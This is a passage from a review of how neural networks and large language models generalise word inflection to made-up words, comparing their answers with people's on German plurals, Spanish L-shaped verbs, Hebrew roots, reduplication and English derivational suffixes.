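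Heitmeier and colleagues took a different approach, the discriminative lexicon, in which a speaker produces a plural from its meaning rather than from the singular. The model represents a word's form by the short strings of letters or sounds in it, and its meaning by a long list of numbers. The meaning of a plural is the noun's list plus a list for "plural". One set of weights maps forms to meanings for understanding words, and another maps meanings to forms for producing them, with no layers in between.

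A made-up noun such as "Bral" has no meaning, so the model computes one, in the form of a list of numbers, by running the word through the weights for understanding. It then subtracts the list for "singular", adds the one for "plural", and runs the result through the weights for production. This gives a set of letter strings, which a separate procedure arranges into a word.

Heitmeier and colleagues tested only the 12 rhymes, partly because the non-rhymes contain letter strings missing from the training data. At first the model's best candidate was a plausible plural for seven of the nouns, and five of those ended in "-en". They then used pairs of letters instead of groups of three and made the lists for number and case much weaker. After these changes, the model produced more varied candidates, such as "Pinden", "Pinder" and "Pinde", and Heitmeier and colleagues concluded that it mirrored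 speakers' uncertainty fairly well.

That conclusion seems generous. Nine of the 12 best candidates still ended in "-en", whereas people used "-e" most. Other candidates included "Spanend" for "Spand". The candidates are ranked without percentages, so nobody can directly compare their spread with that of people's answers. The model also had no information about gender, while the speakers knew that every noun was neuter. Since Heitmeier and colleagues changed the settings after seeing the first results, the improvement needs checking on other nouns, including some that rhyme with no existing word.

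### An irregular stem in Spanish

In German, the difficulty for a network is to extend several patterns in the right proportions. In Spanish, a network may extend an irregular pattern too readily. The verb "poner" (to put) has two present-tense stems, "pon-" and "pong-". The subjunctive is the set of forms used after phrases such as "it is necessary that".

| | Indicative | Subjunctive |
|---|---|---|
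| I | **pong**o | **pong**a |
| you (singular) | pones | **pong**as |
| he or she | pone | **pong**a |
| we | ponemos | **pong**amos |
| you (plural) | ponéis | **pong**áis |
| they | ponen | **pong**an |

The forms with "pong-" make an upside-down L in the table, so linguists call such verbs L-shaped. The "I" form belongs to the indicative but shares its stem with the whole subjunctive, and its meaning doesn't explain why. Spanish pronunciation doesn't require the "g" either, since the regular verb "comer" (to eat) has "como" and "coma", with no "g".

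Speakers could learn this as a general pattern or memorise it verb by verb. Andrew Nevins, Cilene Rodrigues and Kevin Tang tested which they do in 2015, using the invented verbs mentioned earlier. *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney, 2026) reproduces one of the items. Participants read the "tú" ("you") form "llutes" and the "yo" ("I") form "lluso", then had to supply the "tú" form used after "it is necessary that". "Llusas" follows the L-shaped pattern, while "llutas" keeps the stem of "llutes". Another group saw "llutes" and "llusas" and had to supply the "yo" form.

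The 107 speakers were always given the L-shaped stem, but they used it in only 33% of their answers. Nevins and colleagues took this as evidence that the pattern is not part of what speakers know in general.

Cappellaro, Dumrukcic and colleagues (2023), in *The cognitive reality of morphomes. Evidence from Italian*, reached the opposite conclusion in a pilot study of a similar pattern in Italian, where about 60% of participants preferred the L-shaped form. They suggest that the pattern may be more productive in Italian. They also object that the made-up Spanish verbs switched between consonants in ways that no real Spanish verb does, which would have kept people from drawing on verbs like "poner". But their own participants chose between two complete forms, which is easier than producing one, and guessing would have led to the L-shaped form 50% of the time.

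### Two tests of transformers on the Spanish verbs

Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues gave the Spanish test to transformers trained on real verbs. L-shaped verbs made up 10%, 50% or 90% of the training set, with 12 networks for each mixture. The networks used the L-shaped stem in 49%, 44% and 43% of their answers, respectively, while people used it in 33%. The researchers conclude that networks can learn the pattern from the forms alone but extend it more than people do.

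The figures don't show that the networks extended any pattern. Each item offers two stems, so a network that picked one at random would use the L-shaped stem about half the time. If the networks had been extending the pattern, training on more L-shaped verbs should have made them use that stem more, but they used it slightly less. People clearly preferred the regular form, giving roughly two regular answers for every L-shaped one.

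The networks and people also disagreed about individual verbs. Their highest rank correlation was 0.25, for the networks trained on the most realistic mixture, and it was not statistically significant. Those networks used the L-shaped stem more for invented verbs that sounded like real L-shaped ones. People showed no significant effect of this kind, but a modest one could have gone undetected because there were only about 750 human answers, compared with about 8,000 for each group of networks.

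In an earlier paper, *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans*, the same researchers looked at each verb form separately. They compared five transformers that differed mainly in how they handled grammatical tags such as "subjunctive" or "first person". A transformer needs a position number for each input symbol to tell "pongo" from "gopon". Two of the five numbered the tags along with the letters, while the other three gave every tag the same number because their order carries no information.

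This small change helped a lot with real verbs. When 10% of the training verbs were L-shaped, the networks with position-free tags got the stem right for 68% to 75% of unseen L-shaped verbs, compared with 57% and 40% for the other two. The results were different for invented verbs. The table shows how often each used the L-shaped stem, again for networks trained on the 10% mixture.

| | "I" form (%) | Subjunctive forms (%) | All answers (%) |
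|---|---|---|---|
| People | 37 | 27–29 | 33 |
| Networks with numbered tags | 47–50 | 47–50 | 48–49 |
| Networks with position-free tags | 0–4 | 79–88 | 43–44 |

The networks with position-free tags look slightly more like people than the other two do when all answers are pooled, but the least like people when each form is considered separately. Given "lluso" and "llutes", they usually carried "llus-" into the subjunctive, as the L-shaped pattern requires. Given "llutes" and "llusas", however, they almost never produced "lluso". In effect, they used one stem for the indicative and another for the subjunctive, without the exception for the "I" form that makes the pattern L-shaped. The networks with numbered tags stayed close to 50% everywhere. Random choice would again give this result, and so would always copying the stem of whichever form came first, because the researchers presented each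 pair in both orders.

People used the L-shaped stem most in the "I" form, perhaps because it is the most frequent and noticeable of the irregular forms. Their nine-point gap between the "I" and subjunctive forms is less certain than the networks' gap of 75 points or more. Different people supplied the two forms, and individuals varied widely, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. If the three groups in the experiment were about the same size, the nine-point gap is only about twice its standard error.

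The invented verbs alternate between consonants such as /s/ and /t/ or /f/ and /p/, which no Spanish verb does. Nevins and colleagues chose these alternations so that people couldn't simply copy a real verb, but this choice leaves the cause of a failure unclear. A network or person that fails on "lluso" may not have learned the L-shaped pattern, or may have learned it but be unable to apply it to an unfamiliar consonant change.

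An experiment could separate these explanations by testing people and networks on two sets of invented verbs, one with changes like the one between "pones" and "pongo" and the other with changes not found in Spanish. If the networks with position-free tags gave the right "I" form only for the first set, the unfamiliar consonants would explain their errors. If they failed on both, they would lack the general pattern, even if they do well on real verbs. People's answers to the first set would also show whether Spanish speakers are as different from Italian speakers as they seem.

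## Testing sounds and word shapes unlike the training words

Some English speakers pronounce the name "Bach" with a final /x/, a consonant that English doesn't have. It is a voiceless fricative made at the back of the mouth. To form the plural "Bachs", these speakers add /s/, not /z/.

This plural is useful because it separates two accounts of the ending that give the same result for every ordinary English noun. A speaker could have memorised a list of sounds that take /s/, namely /p/, /t/, /k/, /f/ and the "th" of "bath". Or the speaker could add /s/ after any voiceless sound, which is how Mealings, Cox and Demuth (2013) describe the ending. A speaker relying on the list would have to guess after /x/, which isn't on it, while a speaker using the general rule would add /s/ without further learning because /x/ is voiceless.

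Still, "Bachs" doesn't prove that speakers use the property. They could treat /x/ as an odd kind of /k/ and form the plural as in "backs". Or, as with Berko's "biks", they could say /s/ only because /z/ is hard to pronounce there.

A network's output depends heavily on how researchers code the sounds. If each phoneme is an arbitrary symbol, training never adjusts the weights for /x/, so the choice between /s/ and /z/ is random. If each phoneme is a list of properties, words like "cats" and "cups" have already trained the weights for the "voiceless" unit, which /x/ also switches on. A network that passes the "Bach" test may therefore succeed more because of the coding than because of anything it learned.

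### Foreign consonants in Hebrew roots

Few experiments had addressed this question when Berent, Marcus and colleagues (2002) tested Hebrew speakers in *The scope of linguistic generalizations*. In earlier experiments, people had inflected strange verbs such as "ploamph", but the researchers hadn't checked whether those verbs lay outside the sounds of the language. Berent and colleagues define a learner's "training space" as everything it can describe with the sounds or properties of the words it learned from. For a learner that codes words as English phonemes, "blick" is inside this space and "xick", which begins with /x/, is outside it.

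Hebrew speakers form words by combining a root, usually of three consonants, with a pattern of vowels and endings. The root l-m-d, for example, gives "limed" (he taught) and "lamad" (he studied). Many roots repeat a consonant at the end, like s-m-m, but hardly any repeat one at the beginning, like s-s-m. Speakers could know this as a set of facts about particular pairs of consonants, or as a general ban on roots that begin with two identical consonants.

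To separate these possibilities, the researchers invented roots with "ch", "j", "th" and "w", four English consonants that Hebrew lacks. No Hebrew root has a repeated "j", so facts about Hebrew pairs give no reason to prefer r-j-j to j-j-r. Twenty-four native Hebrew-speaking students read sets of three words aloud and ranked the words in each set by how much they sounded like possible Hebrew words. The table gives the average ranks, where 3 is best. The last column gives the ranks from 21 English speakers with no knowledge of Hebrew or related languages, who judged the same words as possible English words.

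| Repeated consonant | Example | Hebrew speakers, no prefix | Hebrew speakers, with prefix | Hebrew speakers, "th" only, no prefix | English speakers, no prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at start of root | jajartem | 1.57 | 1.45 | 1.49 | 2.1 |
| at end of root | rajajtem | 1.99 | 2.15 | 2.00 | 1.5 |
| none | jakartem | 2.44 | 2.41 | 2.51 | 2.5 |

The first two rows are the important comparison because their words contain the same consonants. Hebrew speakers preferred the repetition at the end of the root, even in prefixed words like "hijtajartem", where the repeated "j" doesn't begin the word and a "t" separates the two copies. English speakers had the opposite preference, so the Hebrew result can't come from a general difficulty in hearing or saying words like "jajartem".

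The "th" words are the strictest test. A learner could describe "j" and "ch" by recombining properties of Hebrew consonants, but Berent and colleagues argue that "th" needs a wider channel between the tongue and the roof of the mouth than any similar Hebrew sound has. Loanwords support their argument, since Hebrew speakers usually keep the "j" of "job" but say "termometer" for "thermometer".

Ranking words side by side may have drawn attention to the repetition, so another 20 students rated the words one at a time, in random order, from 1 to 5. The preference was weaker but still significant, with average ratings of 2.71 and 2.89 for words without a prefix and 2.57 and 2.91 for words with one. Twenty more students had to decide quickly whether each prefixed word was real. They rejected words with the repetition at the start of the root 60 milliseconds faster than those with it at the end,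 and 159 milliseconds faster when the consonant was "th".

All these students were fluent in English, however, so they would already have learned to recognise and produce "th", which Hebrew lacks. English is unlikely to have taught them the restriction, given the English speakers' preference. But a network trained only on Hebrew would not have encountered "th", so a fair comparison should include some English words in its training.

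### Infants and repeated syllables

In 1999, Gary Marcus and three colleagues looked for a similar ability in seven-month-old infants, who had far less experience of language. One group heard sequences with an ABA pattern, such as "ga ti ga", and the other heard an ABB pattern, such as "ga ti ti". Both groups then heard sequences of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". The experimenters measured how long the infants looked towards the source of the sound, assuming they would attend longer to something unexpected.

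The 16 infants looked for an average of 9.0 seconds when the pattern was new and 6.3 seconds when they had heard it before. A second experiment used syllables chosen so that infants couldn't succeed by learning sequences of properties such as voiced and voiceless. A third used the patterns AAB and ABB, which both contain an immediate repetition, so infants couldn't tell them apart just by noticing a repetition. In both of these experiments, infants again looked longer when the pattern was new.

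These syllables were new to the experiment but made of ordinary English sounds, which the infants had heard many times. The results therefore show that the infants extended a pattern to new combinations of familiar sounds, not to unfamiliar sounds.

### The argument for variables

Marcus and his colleagues concluded that infants use variables, which are symbols that can stand for any item, like x in algebra. The ABB pattern becomes "any syllable X, followed by any syllable Y, followed by Y again", and the Hebrew restriction becomes "no root begins with XX". Such a rule applies to any sound the speaker can represent, however unfamiliar.

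Suppose a network has one input unit and one output unit for each consonant, and its task is to repeat the consonant it receives. Training on /p/, /b/ and /t/ strengthens the connections between the matching units. But, as in the 1986 past-tense network, a connection changes only when its input unit is active. The connections from the /d/ unit keep their starting values, so training does not teach the network to output /d/ when it receives /d/. Marcus showed that the same limit applies to a class of layered networks without variables.

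One reply is that sounds share properties. If the network's units stand for properties, /b/ trains the unit for voicing and /t/ trains the units for tongue position, so the network may be able to repeat /d/. It would still have the same problem with /n/ if none of the training sounds was nasal. Similarly, someone who rejects the variable account of Hebrew could try to describe "th" using only properties of Hebrew sounds.

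Berent and colleagues accept that such a description may exist but expect it to cause trouble elsewhere. Hebrew roots often end in two identical consonants, like d-m-m, but rarely in two different ones made with the same part of the mouth, like d-m-b. A network that represents consonants only by their properties could learn from the many roots like d-m-m that two lip consonants are fine at the end, and wrongly accept d-m-b. This worry is reasonable, but it is a prediction rather than a result from an actual network.

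The other reply is that networks need suitable training, which is difficult to provide without also giving them the answer. *Learning reduplication with a neural network that lacks explicit variables* (Prickett, Traylor and Pater, 2022) reviews three conditions that Shultz and Bale set in 2001 for a convincing simulation of the infants. The training data must not include extra examples generated by a rule about identity, the network's design must not explicitly compare different points in time, and the network must make larger errors on the unfamiliar pattern than on the familiar one.

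Most early attempts failed at least one condition. Seidenberg and Elman first trained their network to report whether each syllable was the same as the one before, which was practice the infants hadn't had. Christiansen and Curtin's network made larger errors on the familiar pattern. Altmann's network worked with only a minority of the starting weights that later researchers tried. Unlike people, it also preferred sequences like "ba ba ba" to the pattern it had learned.

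### Networks that learn to repeat

Many languages repeat all or part of a word to change its meaning, which linguists call reduplication. In Karao, "manbakal" means that two people fight each other, and "manbabakal" means that more than two do. *Acquiring Receptive Morphology* reports that early recurrent networks had trouble even recognising such repetition.

Prickett and colleagues tested a sequence-to-sequence network that represented each sound by its properties. They left out attention because it might count as a built-in variable. They first trained the network on random syllables, to stand in for the infants' experience of English. They then trained it on the infants' sequences to predict the third syllable from the first two (or, in the third experiment, the middle syllable from the other two). The table compares the network's average error with the infants' looking times.

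| Experiment | Infants, familiar pattern (s) | Infants, new pattern (s) | Network error, familiar pattern | Network error, new pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ABA, ABB) | 6.3 | 9.0 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 2 (ABA, ABB) | 5.6 | 7.35 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 3 (AAB, ABB) | 6.4 | 8.5 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The differences are in the right direction and statistically significant, but tiny. The researchers used pilot runs to find out how many simulations they would need for significance, so significance alone is weak evidence here. They suggest that infants benefit from hearing repetition in words like "mama", and the differences grew when they added repeated syllables to the network's early training. Adding them is realistic but departs from the first of Shultz and Bale's conditions.

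They then trained the network on a simpler task, turning "ba" into "baba", and distinguished three kinds of new input. The easiest is a new syllable made of sounds the network has already repeated. A new sound whose properties are all familiar, like /d/ after training on /b/ and /t/, is harder. The hardest is a sound with a new property, like /n/ when the training included no nasals.

An earlier paper by Prickett, Traylor and Pater, *Seq2Seq Models with Dropout can Learn Generalizable Reduplication*, reports that such a network can extend reduplication to new sounds if training includes dropout. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step, so the network can't rely too much on any one of them. The result counters the claim that a network without built-in variables can copy only sounds it was trained to copy, but not the harder claim about new properties, which the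 Hebrew "th" words address.

In simulations by Nelson, Dolatian and colleagues, by contrast, networks learned reduplication that extended to new words only if they had attention, which lets a network look back at the sound it has to copy. *Identity-Based Patterns in Deep Convolutional Networks (2020)* objects that most models of reduplication receive words already divided into phonemes, whereas infants have to start from speech. Its own network learned from recordings. The training data included /s/ but no reduplicated words that began with it, and the network could still produce such words.

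The dispute is now partly about what counts as a variable, a term that, according to Prickett and colleagues, has no formal definition in this field. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that modern networks match people well enough at combining familiar parts to undermine the case for symbols in the mind. They also compare how attention looks up information with a conventional computer's memory operations. But much of their evidence comes from large language models, or from networks trained on many related tasks to learn new ones quickly. They acknowledge that a new architecture alone doesn't solve the problem, so their argument gives little reason to expect a small network trained only on a list of verbs to handle unfamiliar ones.

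### Copying an unfamiliar stem

Like the 1986 network, a sequence-to-sequence model has to reproduce a word's stem as well as choose the right ending. If it has trained on few different words, it can do well by memorising which letters follow each other in those words, without learning to copy, and it then distorts new stems. Berent and colleagues point out that the analogical models Eddington defended avoided this difficulty because they only chose between "regular" and "irregular", without producing the past tense.

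Liu and Hulden (2022), in *Can a Transformer Pass the Wug Test?*, measured how serious the problem is. In each of six languages, they trained transformers first on about 1,000 inflected forms from 764 to 985 different words, then on all the forms of just 100 words, none of which was in the test. The table shows accuracy on the same test words, and the last column shows accuracy after training on the 100 words plus 2,000 invented examples.

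| Language | Many words (%) | 100 words (%) | 100 words and invented examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 79.5 | 16.2 | 54.2 |
| Finnish | 75.6 | 5.7 | 68.5 |
| German | 70.8 | 9.0 | 62.6 |
| Russian | 78.0 | 19.0 | 69.3 |
| Spanish | 89.9 | 32.4 | 91.9 |
| Turkish | 88.1 | 32.2 | 70.3 |

In Finnish, the 100 words supplied 7,136 training forms, seven times as many as before, yet accuracy fell sharply. Familiarity with the test words explains little of this drop, since only 3% of them had been in the larger set of Finnish words. The network lacked variety in its training words. Kirov and Cotterell's network trained on thousands of different verbs, which helps explain why it copied new English stems so well.

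More words also teach a network which endings go with which kinds of noun or verb, so copying may not account for the whole drop. But accuracy also fell in six African languages whose inflection is very regular in this data. In Swahili it went from 99% to 45%, and invented examples brought it back to 97%. (The original Swahili test used words that had appeared in training in other forms, so that drop does partly reflect familiarity.)

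To make an invented example, Liu and Hulden took a real pair such as German "gleichen" and "gleichest", found the part that the two forms share, and replaced it with nonsense to get "eizientsatin" and "eizientsatist". The endings stay the same while the stem changes, so the network practices copying whatever comes before the ending. Nonsense made from strings of two to four letters found in real words generally worked better than nonsense made from single letters. Accuracy also rose sharply when they instead had the network copy the test words unchanged, without showing it any of their inflected forms, which suggests that the stems had caused much of the difficulty.

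The invented stems in these tests are new words made only of familiar letters, so they give a network no practice with letters missing from the training words. They also don't settle the dispute about variables, because the program that makes them copies arbitrary strings. Under Shultz and Bale's first condition, training a network on such examples counts as outside help.

*One Wug, Two Wug+s Transformer Inflection Models Hallucinate Affixes (2022)* found that training on invented examples improved accuracy on new words overall but greatly reduced it for reduplicated forms, because the networks treated the repeated part as an ordinary affix. For example, if "pula" becomes "pupula", a program that invents an example by replacing only "pula" with "kito" would teach the network that "kito" becomes "pukito" instead of "kikito".

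A network that copies a strange stem perfectly may still choose the wrong ending, especially when the right one is a rare default, as German "-s" is claimed to be. In *Probing Neural Network Generalization using Default Patterns*, Prickett, Niu and Pertsova (2025) taught a simple invented language to a recurrent network, a transformer and a logistic regression, a much simpler statistical model. All three had the most trouble when the default applied to only a minority of words. They eventually learned such defaults and applied them to new words, but there were limits to how far they extended them.

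### Stress and longer words

Stress depends more on the shape of a word than on its individual sounds. Some languages stress the first syllable and others the second to last, and in many, stress also depends on whether a syllable is heavy (for instance, because it has a long vowel). In *Learning and generalizing stress patterns with a sequence-to-sequence neural network*, Prickett and Pater (2025) trained a network on 124 invented languages that linguists use to test theories of stress. In a very high proportion of runs, the network learned the language's stress pattern and could apply it to new words.

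The same network could learn words whose stress the general pattern doesn't predict. Prickett and Pater also simulated networks interacting with each other and found a bias towards systematic stress, even though each network could memorise its training data. The comparison here is with the patterns of invented languages, not with speakers' answers as in the German and Spanish tests, so it doesn't show that the network extends stress as people do.

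New words of a familiar length are also a fairly easy test. Suppose every training word has four syllables and stress on the third. A network could learn to stress the third syllable from the start or the second from the end, and either rule would work for any new four-syllable word. In a six-syllable word, the first rule would put stress on the third syllable and the second rule would put it on the fifth. Griffiths and colleagues note that many standard networks do poorly on sequences longer than those in their training data, although better ways of coding position can help. People have trouble with some long sequences too, so researchers should test people on the same long words before counting a network's errors as a difference from people.

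## Testing large language models and finding out how they choose a form

The networks described so far mostly learned from word lists that researchers had put together. Large language models process letters instead of sounds, and they learn from text that their developers often keep private. Researchers can still test these models with made-up words, but they have to choose how to get an answer, and the answer is harder to interpret.

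### Asking for a form or comparing probabilities

The simplest method is to ask the model for the form. In *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs*, Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to fill in the past tense of made-up verbs. They tried six prompts, which varied in how much context surrounded the verb and in whether they included no worked examples, one or several. GPT-3.5's score on the same 50 English verbs ranged from 58% to 83%, depending on the prompt. A short prompt with one example produced the highest score. A result from a single prompt can therefore badly understate what a model can do.

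The other method uses the probabilities that a language model gives to the possible next pieces of text. A researcher can test whether a model would turn the made-up adjective "pepulative" into "pepulativity" or "pepulativeness" by entering a prompt that contains the adjective and comparing the probabilities of the two nouns as continuations. Each noun consists of several pieces, so its probability is the product of the pieces' probabilities.

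Comparing probabilities gives a graded preference without repeated sampling, but only between forms the researcher thought of. A form that splits into more pieces can also score lower simply because each extra piece multiplies the total by a number below 1. And companies don't always reveal the probabilities. In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) compared probabilities for GPT-J, an open model, but had to prompt GPT-4 to choose a form.

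### Spelling, tokens and published test words

The children in Berko's study said "wugs" with /z/ and "biks" with /s/, but in writing both plurals add "s". A language model that writes them correctly shows that it can choose between "s" and "es", which is only part of what Berko tested. To study a sound pattern in a language model, researchers need one that is visible in spelling, such as the choice between "a" and "an".

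Splitting words into tokens adds another complication, for real words as well as made-up ones. GPT-4o treats "glass" as one token but splits "glitter" into "gl" and "itter", and "glisten" into "g" and "listen". Chen and colleagues cite work by Haslett in which models judged the French verb form "entrons" to be unlike "portons" and "sortons", though all three end in "-ons". In "entrons", that ending is part of the token "rons".

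Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, argue that this splitting limits what models can represent about how words sound. But Weissweiler and colleagues found no significant difference in GPT-3.5's accuracy between made-up words split into few tokens and those split into many. The number of tokens is a crude measure, though, because it doesn't show whether the words were split in useful places.

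Published test words are also a problem, because a model that answers "wugs" may have been trained on text about Berko's experiment. Dang, Raviv and Galke (2024), in *Morphology Matters*, translated Berko's questions into other languages. Vietnamese verbs don't change in the past tense, but when the researchers presented "bing" as a Vietnamese verb, a model answered "binged". They suggest that the model was trained mostly on English and that its training data may also have included the original test.

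New test words avoid this problem, and researchers can check that the words are new if the training text is public. Hofmann and colleagues confirmed that neither their made-up adjectives nor the nouns formed from them occurred in GPT-J's training text.

### High scores and people's answers

Weissweiler and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on English and Tamil past tenses, German noun plurals and several Turkish forms. They counted an answer as correct if it was among the five most common human answers. Turkish allows only one answer, which they took from a single speaker. The table compares the model with people, with a simple program that learns which endings to add or replace, and with a version of Albright and Hayes's rule learner. The figures for people show how well one person's answers agreed with everyone else's.

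| Language | GPT-3.5, worst to best prompt (%) | People (%) | Ending program (%) | Rule learner (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58–83 | 88 | 100 | 62 |
| German | 85–89 | 88 | 94 | 64 |
| Tamil | 0–43 | 44 | 61 | 49 |
| Turkish | 3–59 | | 60 | 40 |

The Turkish figures come from only ten nouns, and the Tamil figures come from verbs on which the five speakers often disagreed. The rule learner may also have been at a disadvantage because it worked with sounds, which the researchers had to derive from the spelling.

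A program that adds "-ed" to every verb scored higher than the average English speaker, which shows that the score does not measure how closely a system resembles people. The most common human answer for all 50 English verbs was the regular past tense, so the program got every verb right. People lose points whenever they give a less common answer.

If only the most common answer counts as correct, a model that matches people's spread of answers, as in frequency matching, scores lower than one that always gives the most common answer. If several answers count as correct, both models can get full marks, so the test doesn't distinguish them.

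In German, GPT-3.5's best score was 89%, and Weissweiler and colleagues concluded that it could go no higher because people disagreed with each other about the answers. But the model also extended two of the most productive plural endings further than people did. For nouns that people usually gave "-e", it used "-en" in 77 answers and "-s" in 79. The networks that McCurdy and colleagues trained only on German nouns instead used "-e" too often.

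Many of GPT-3.5's errors were forms of real words. It gave "blushed" as the past tense of "blus", "fried" for "fride", and "Ozeane" (oceans) as the plural of "Ozeak". These errors were most common in English and German, the languages for which it had the most text. Weissweiler and colleagues suspect that the model arrives at a meaning suggested by the prompt and produces a real word if one is close enough. However, they made the English verbs by changing one or two letters of real ones, which gave the model many chances to make such errors. Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, found a similar dependence on known words in syntax. People could use the invented verb "blorked" in the passive after seeing it only in active sentences, but small language models could do this only if the verb could have a meaning like that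 of an existing one.

### Complexity or amount of text

GPT-3.5 did better in German than in English, although German plurals are much less predictable than English past tenses. This raised the question of what makes a language easy for a model, and two later studies reached opposite conclusions.

Dang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 23 of Berko's questions in six languages. Native speakers with linguistic training, mostly one per language, corrected the translations and rated each answer from 1 to 5. The irregularity score in the table measures how varied the words in a language's texts are. The researchers used it to estimate how hard the language's word forms are to predict.

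| Language | Share of GPT-3's training text (%) | Irregularity score | GPT-3.5 correct (%) | GPT-4 correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 0.03 | −1.21 | 87 | 91 |
| French | 1.78 | 0.05 | 52 | 87 |
| Spanish | 0.79 | 0.05 | 78 | 70 |
| Romanian | 0.17 | 0.11 | 56 | 65 |
| Portuguese | 0.54 | 0.29 | 56 | 74 |
| German | 1.68 | 0.46 | 66 | 62 |

The models did worse in languages with higher irregularity scores, while the amount of text made no detectable difference. But this result depends heavily on Vietnamese, where repeating the made-up word is often correct because words don't change form. In the other five languages, the two models' average scores range from about 60% to 74%. Each average comes from only 46 answers, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

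The scoring rule also strongly affects the German results. GPT-3.5 scored 66% here and 86% in the most similar condition of the 2023 study by Weissweiler and colleagues. That 86% fell to 62% when they counted only the most common human answer as correct.

In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Grok 3, DeepSeek, Mistral and BERT, an older type of model that fills in missing words. They used 30 made-up nouns in each of four languages and compared the models with 40 speakers per language. BERT failed almost completely, so they left it out of most comparisons. The table shows the speakers' scores and the two factors that might predict the models' scores.

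| Language | Speakers correct (%) | Complexity score | Number of speakers (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 84.8 | 0.29 | 1,500 |
| Spanish | 95.7 | 0.41 | 488 |
| Catalan | 90.9 | 0.42 | 8 |
| Greek | 94.8 | 0.49 | 12 |

Mistral got every English plural right, and four models got every Spanish one right. Overall, the models did about as well as people in Spanish, Catalan and Greek, but significantly better in English. They did best in Spanish, followed by English, Greek and Catalan. A language's number of speakers, used as an estimate of the amount of text, predicted the models' accuracy better than its complexity did.

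The English result doesn't mean that the models knew English plurals better than English speakers do. The researchers chose one correct plural for each noun in advance. English speakers got no credit for writing "sungi" as the plural of "sungus", following words like "fungus", or for writing "nandys" instead of "nandies", which sounds the same. Some people also misunderstood the task and typed "yes".

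The test words may also have been easy. The researchers made them by changing the first consonant of a real word, as in "sottle" and "rospital". Someone who thinks of "bottles" and "hospitals" can form the plurals of the made-up words without knowing anything more general.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different kinds of complexity. Pantelidou and colleagues scored how many distinctions a language marks and how much it uses endings to mark them. Dang and colleagues also tried a measure of how rich a language's inflection is, and it had no significant effect. Neither study found that having many endings was the main obstacle. They do disagree about the amount of training text, but neither team had figures for the models it tested. Dang and colleagues used the figures for GPT-3, an earlier model. The number of speakers is at best a rough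 guide to the amount of text, since Catalan has more text online than its number of speakers would suggest.

Four or six languages are also too few to separate the two explanations. In the 2026 study, the explanations predict different orders only for Catalan and Greek. The models did worse in Catalan, where some of their errors involved spelling changes, such as "fronjes" for "fronges", and others involved an extra consonant, such as "famís" for "famins". The results of *Morphemes Without Borders* (2026) are similarly hard to interpret. It tested language models on Arabic, which forms words from roots much as Hebrew does. Some models did well on both real and made-up roots, while others rarely exceeded 60% and did much worse on the made-up ones. Most did better with instructions in English than in Arabic. The paper attributes this both to the complexity of Arabic and to a shortage of Arabic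 examples when the models were trained to follow instructions.

Comparing several patterns within one language would isolate predictability better, because the model and the overall amount of training text would stay the same. Hofmann and colleagues did this in English, though for a different reason.

### Pronouncing made-up words

People usually agree on how to pronounce some made-up written words but not others. *Investigating LLM's Knowledge about English G2P Rules and Pronunciation with Pseudo-words* (Yao, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, compared people's pronunciations with language models' predictions. ("G2P" means turning letters into phonemes.) When all the people agreed, the models gave the same pronunciation 80% of the time. The models' answers also varied more between runs on words that people disagreed about.

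That second result matters because it concerns the spread of answers. A model that learned only the usual sound of each letter combination could pass the first test, but it would give the same answer every time. The models still relied too much on the most common sounds, and Yao found many words for which their predictions were far from people's.

GPT-5.4, the most powerful model in the study, did not do significantly better than the much weaker Llama 3. SpeechT5, a far smaller model trained on text and recordings, matched people more closely than any of the language models did on several measures. Training a larger model on more text may therefore help little with a task that depends on sound, though SpeechT5 also differs from the others because it was built to turn writing into speech.

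### Why GPT-J chooses "-ity" or "-ness"

A language model that adds "-s" to every made-up noun could be using either a rule or analogy. Hofmann and colleagues chose to test the endings that turn English adjectives into nouns, because using a rule would produce different results from using analogy.

Adjectives ending in "-able" usually form nouns with "-ity", as in "availability", and those ending in "-ish" with "-ness", as in "selfishness". Adjectives ending in "-ive" and "-ous" can take either, as in "sensitivity" and "hyperactiveness". The researchers made up 50 adjectives for each of the four endings, such as "tegornable", "friquish", "cormasive" and "momogorous". They used 12 prompts to compare the probabilities GPT-J assigned to the "-ity" and "-ness" nouns.

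They also trained Albright and Hayes's rule learner and the Generalized Context Model, which works by analogy, on the adjectives and nouns in GPT-J's own training text. They trained one version of each learner on types and another on tokens (occurrences of a word, not chunks of text). A version that chose the same endings as GPT-J might show how GPT-J had generalised.

All four versions made the same choices for "-able" and "-ish", so they matched GPT-J equally well, at 89% for "-able" and 99.7% for "-ish". The researchers' main objection to earlier work is that it inferred rules from regular behavior like this, which doesn't distinguish the versions. The versions did differ on adjectives that vary in which ending they take. The table shows how often each version agreed with GPT-J, and how often it agreed with the ending that most of 22 English speakers chose.

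| | GPT-J, -ive (%) | GPT-J, -ous (%) | People, -ive (%) | People, -ous (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, types | 66 | 66 | 72 | 56 |
| Rules, tokens | 66 | 61 | 68 | 52 |
| Analogy, types | 62 | 61 | 76 | 64 |
| Analogy, tokens | 69 | 70 | 70 | 52 |
| GPT-J | | | 63 | 50 |
| GPT-4 | | | 44 | 40 |

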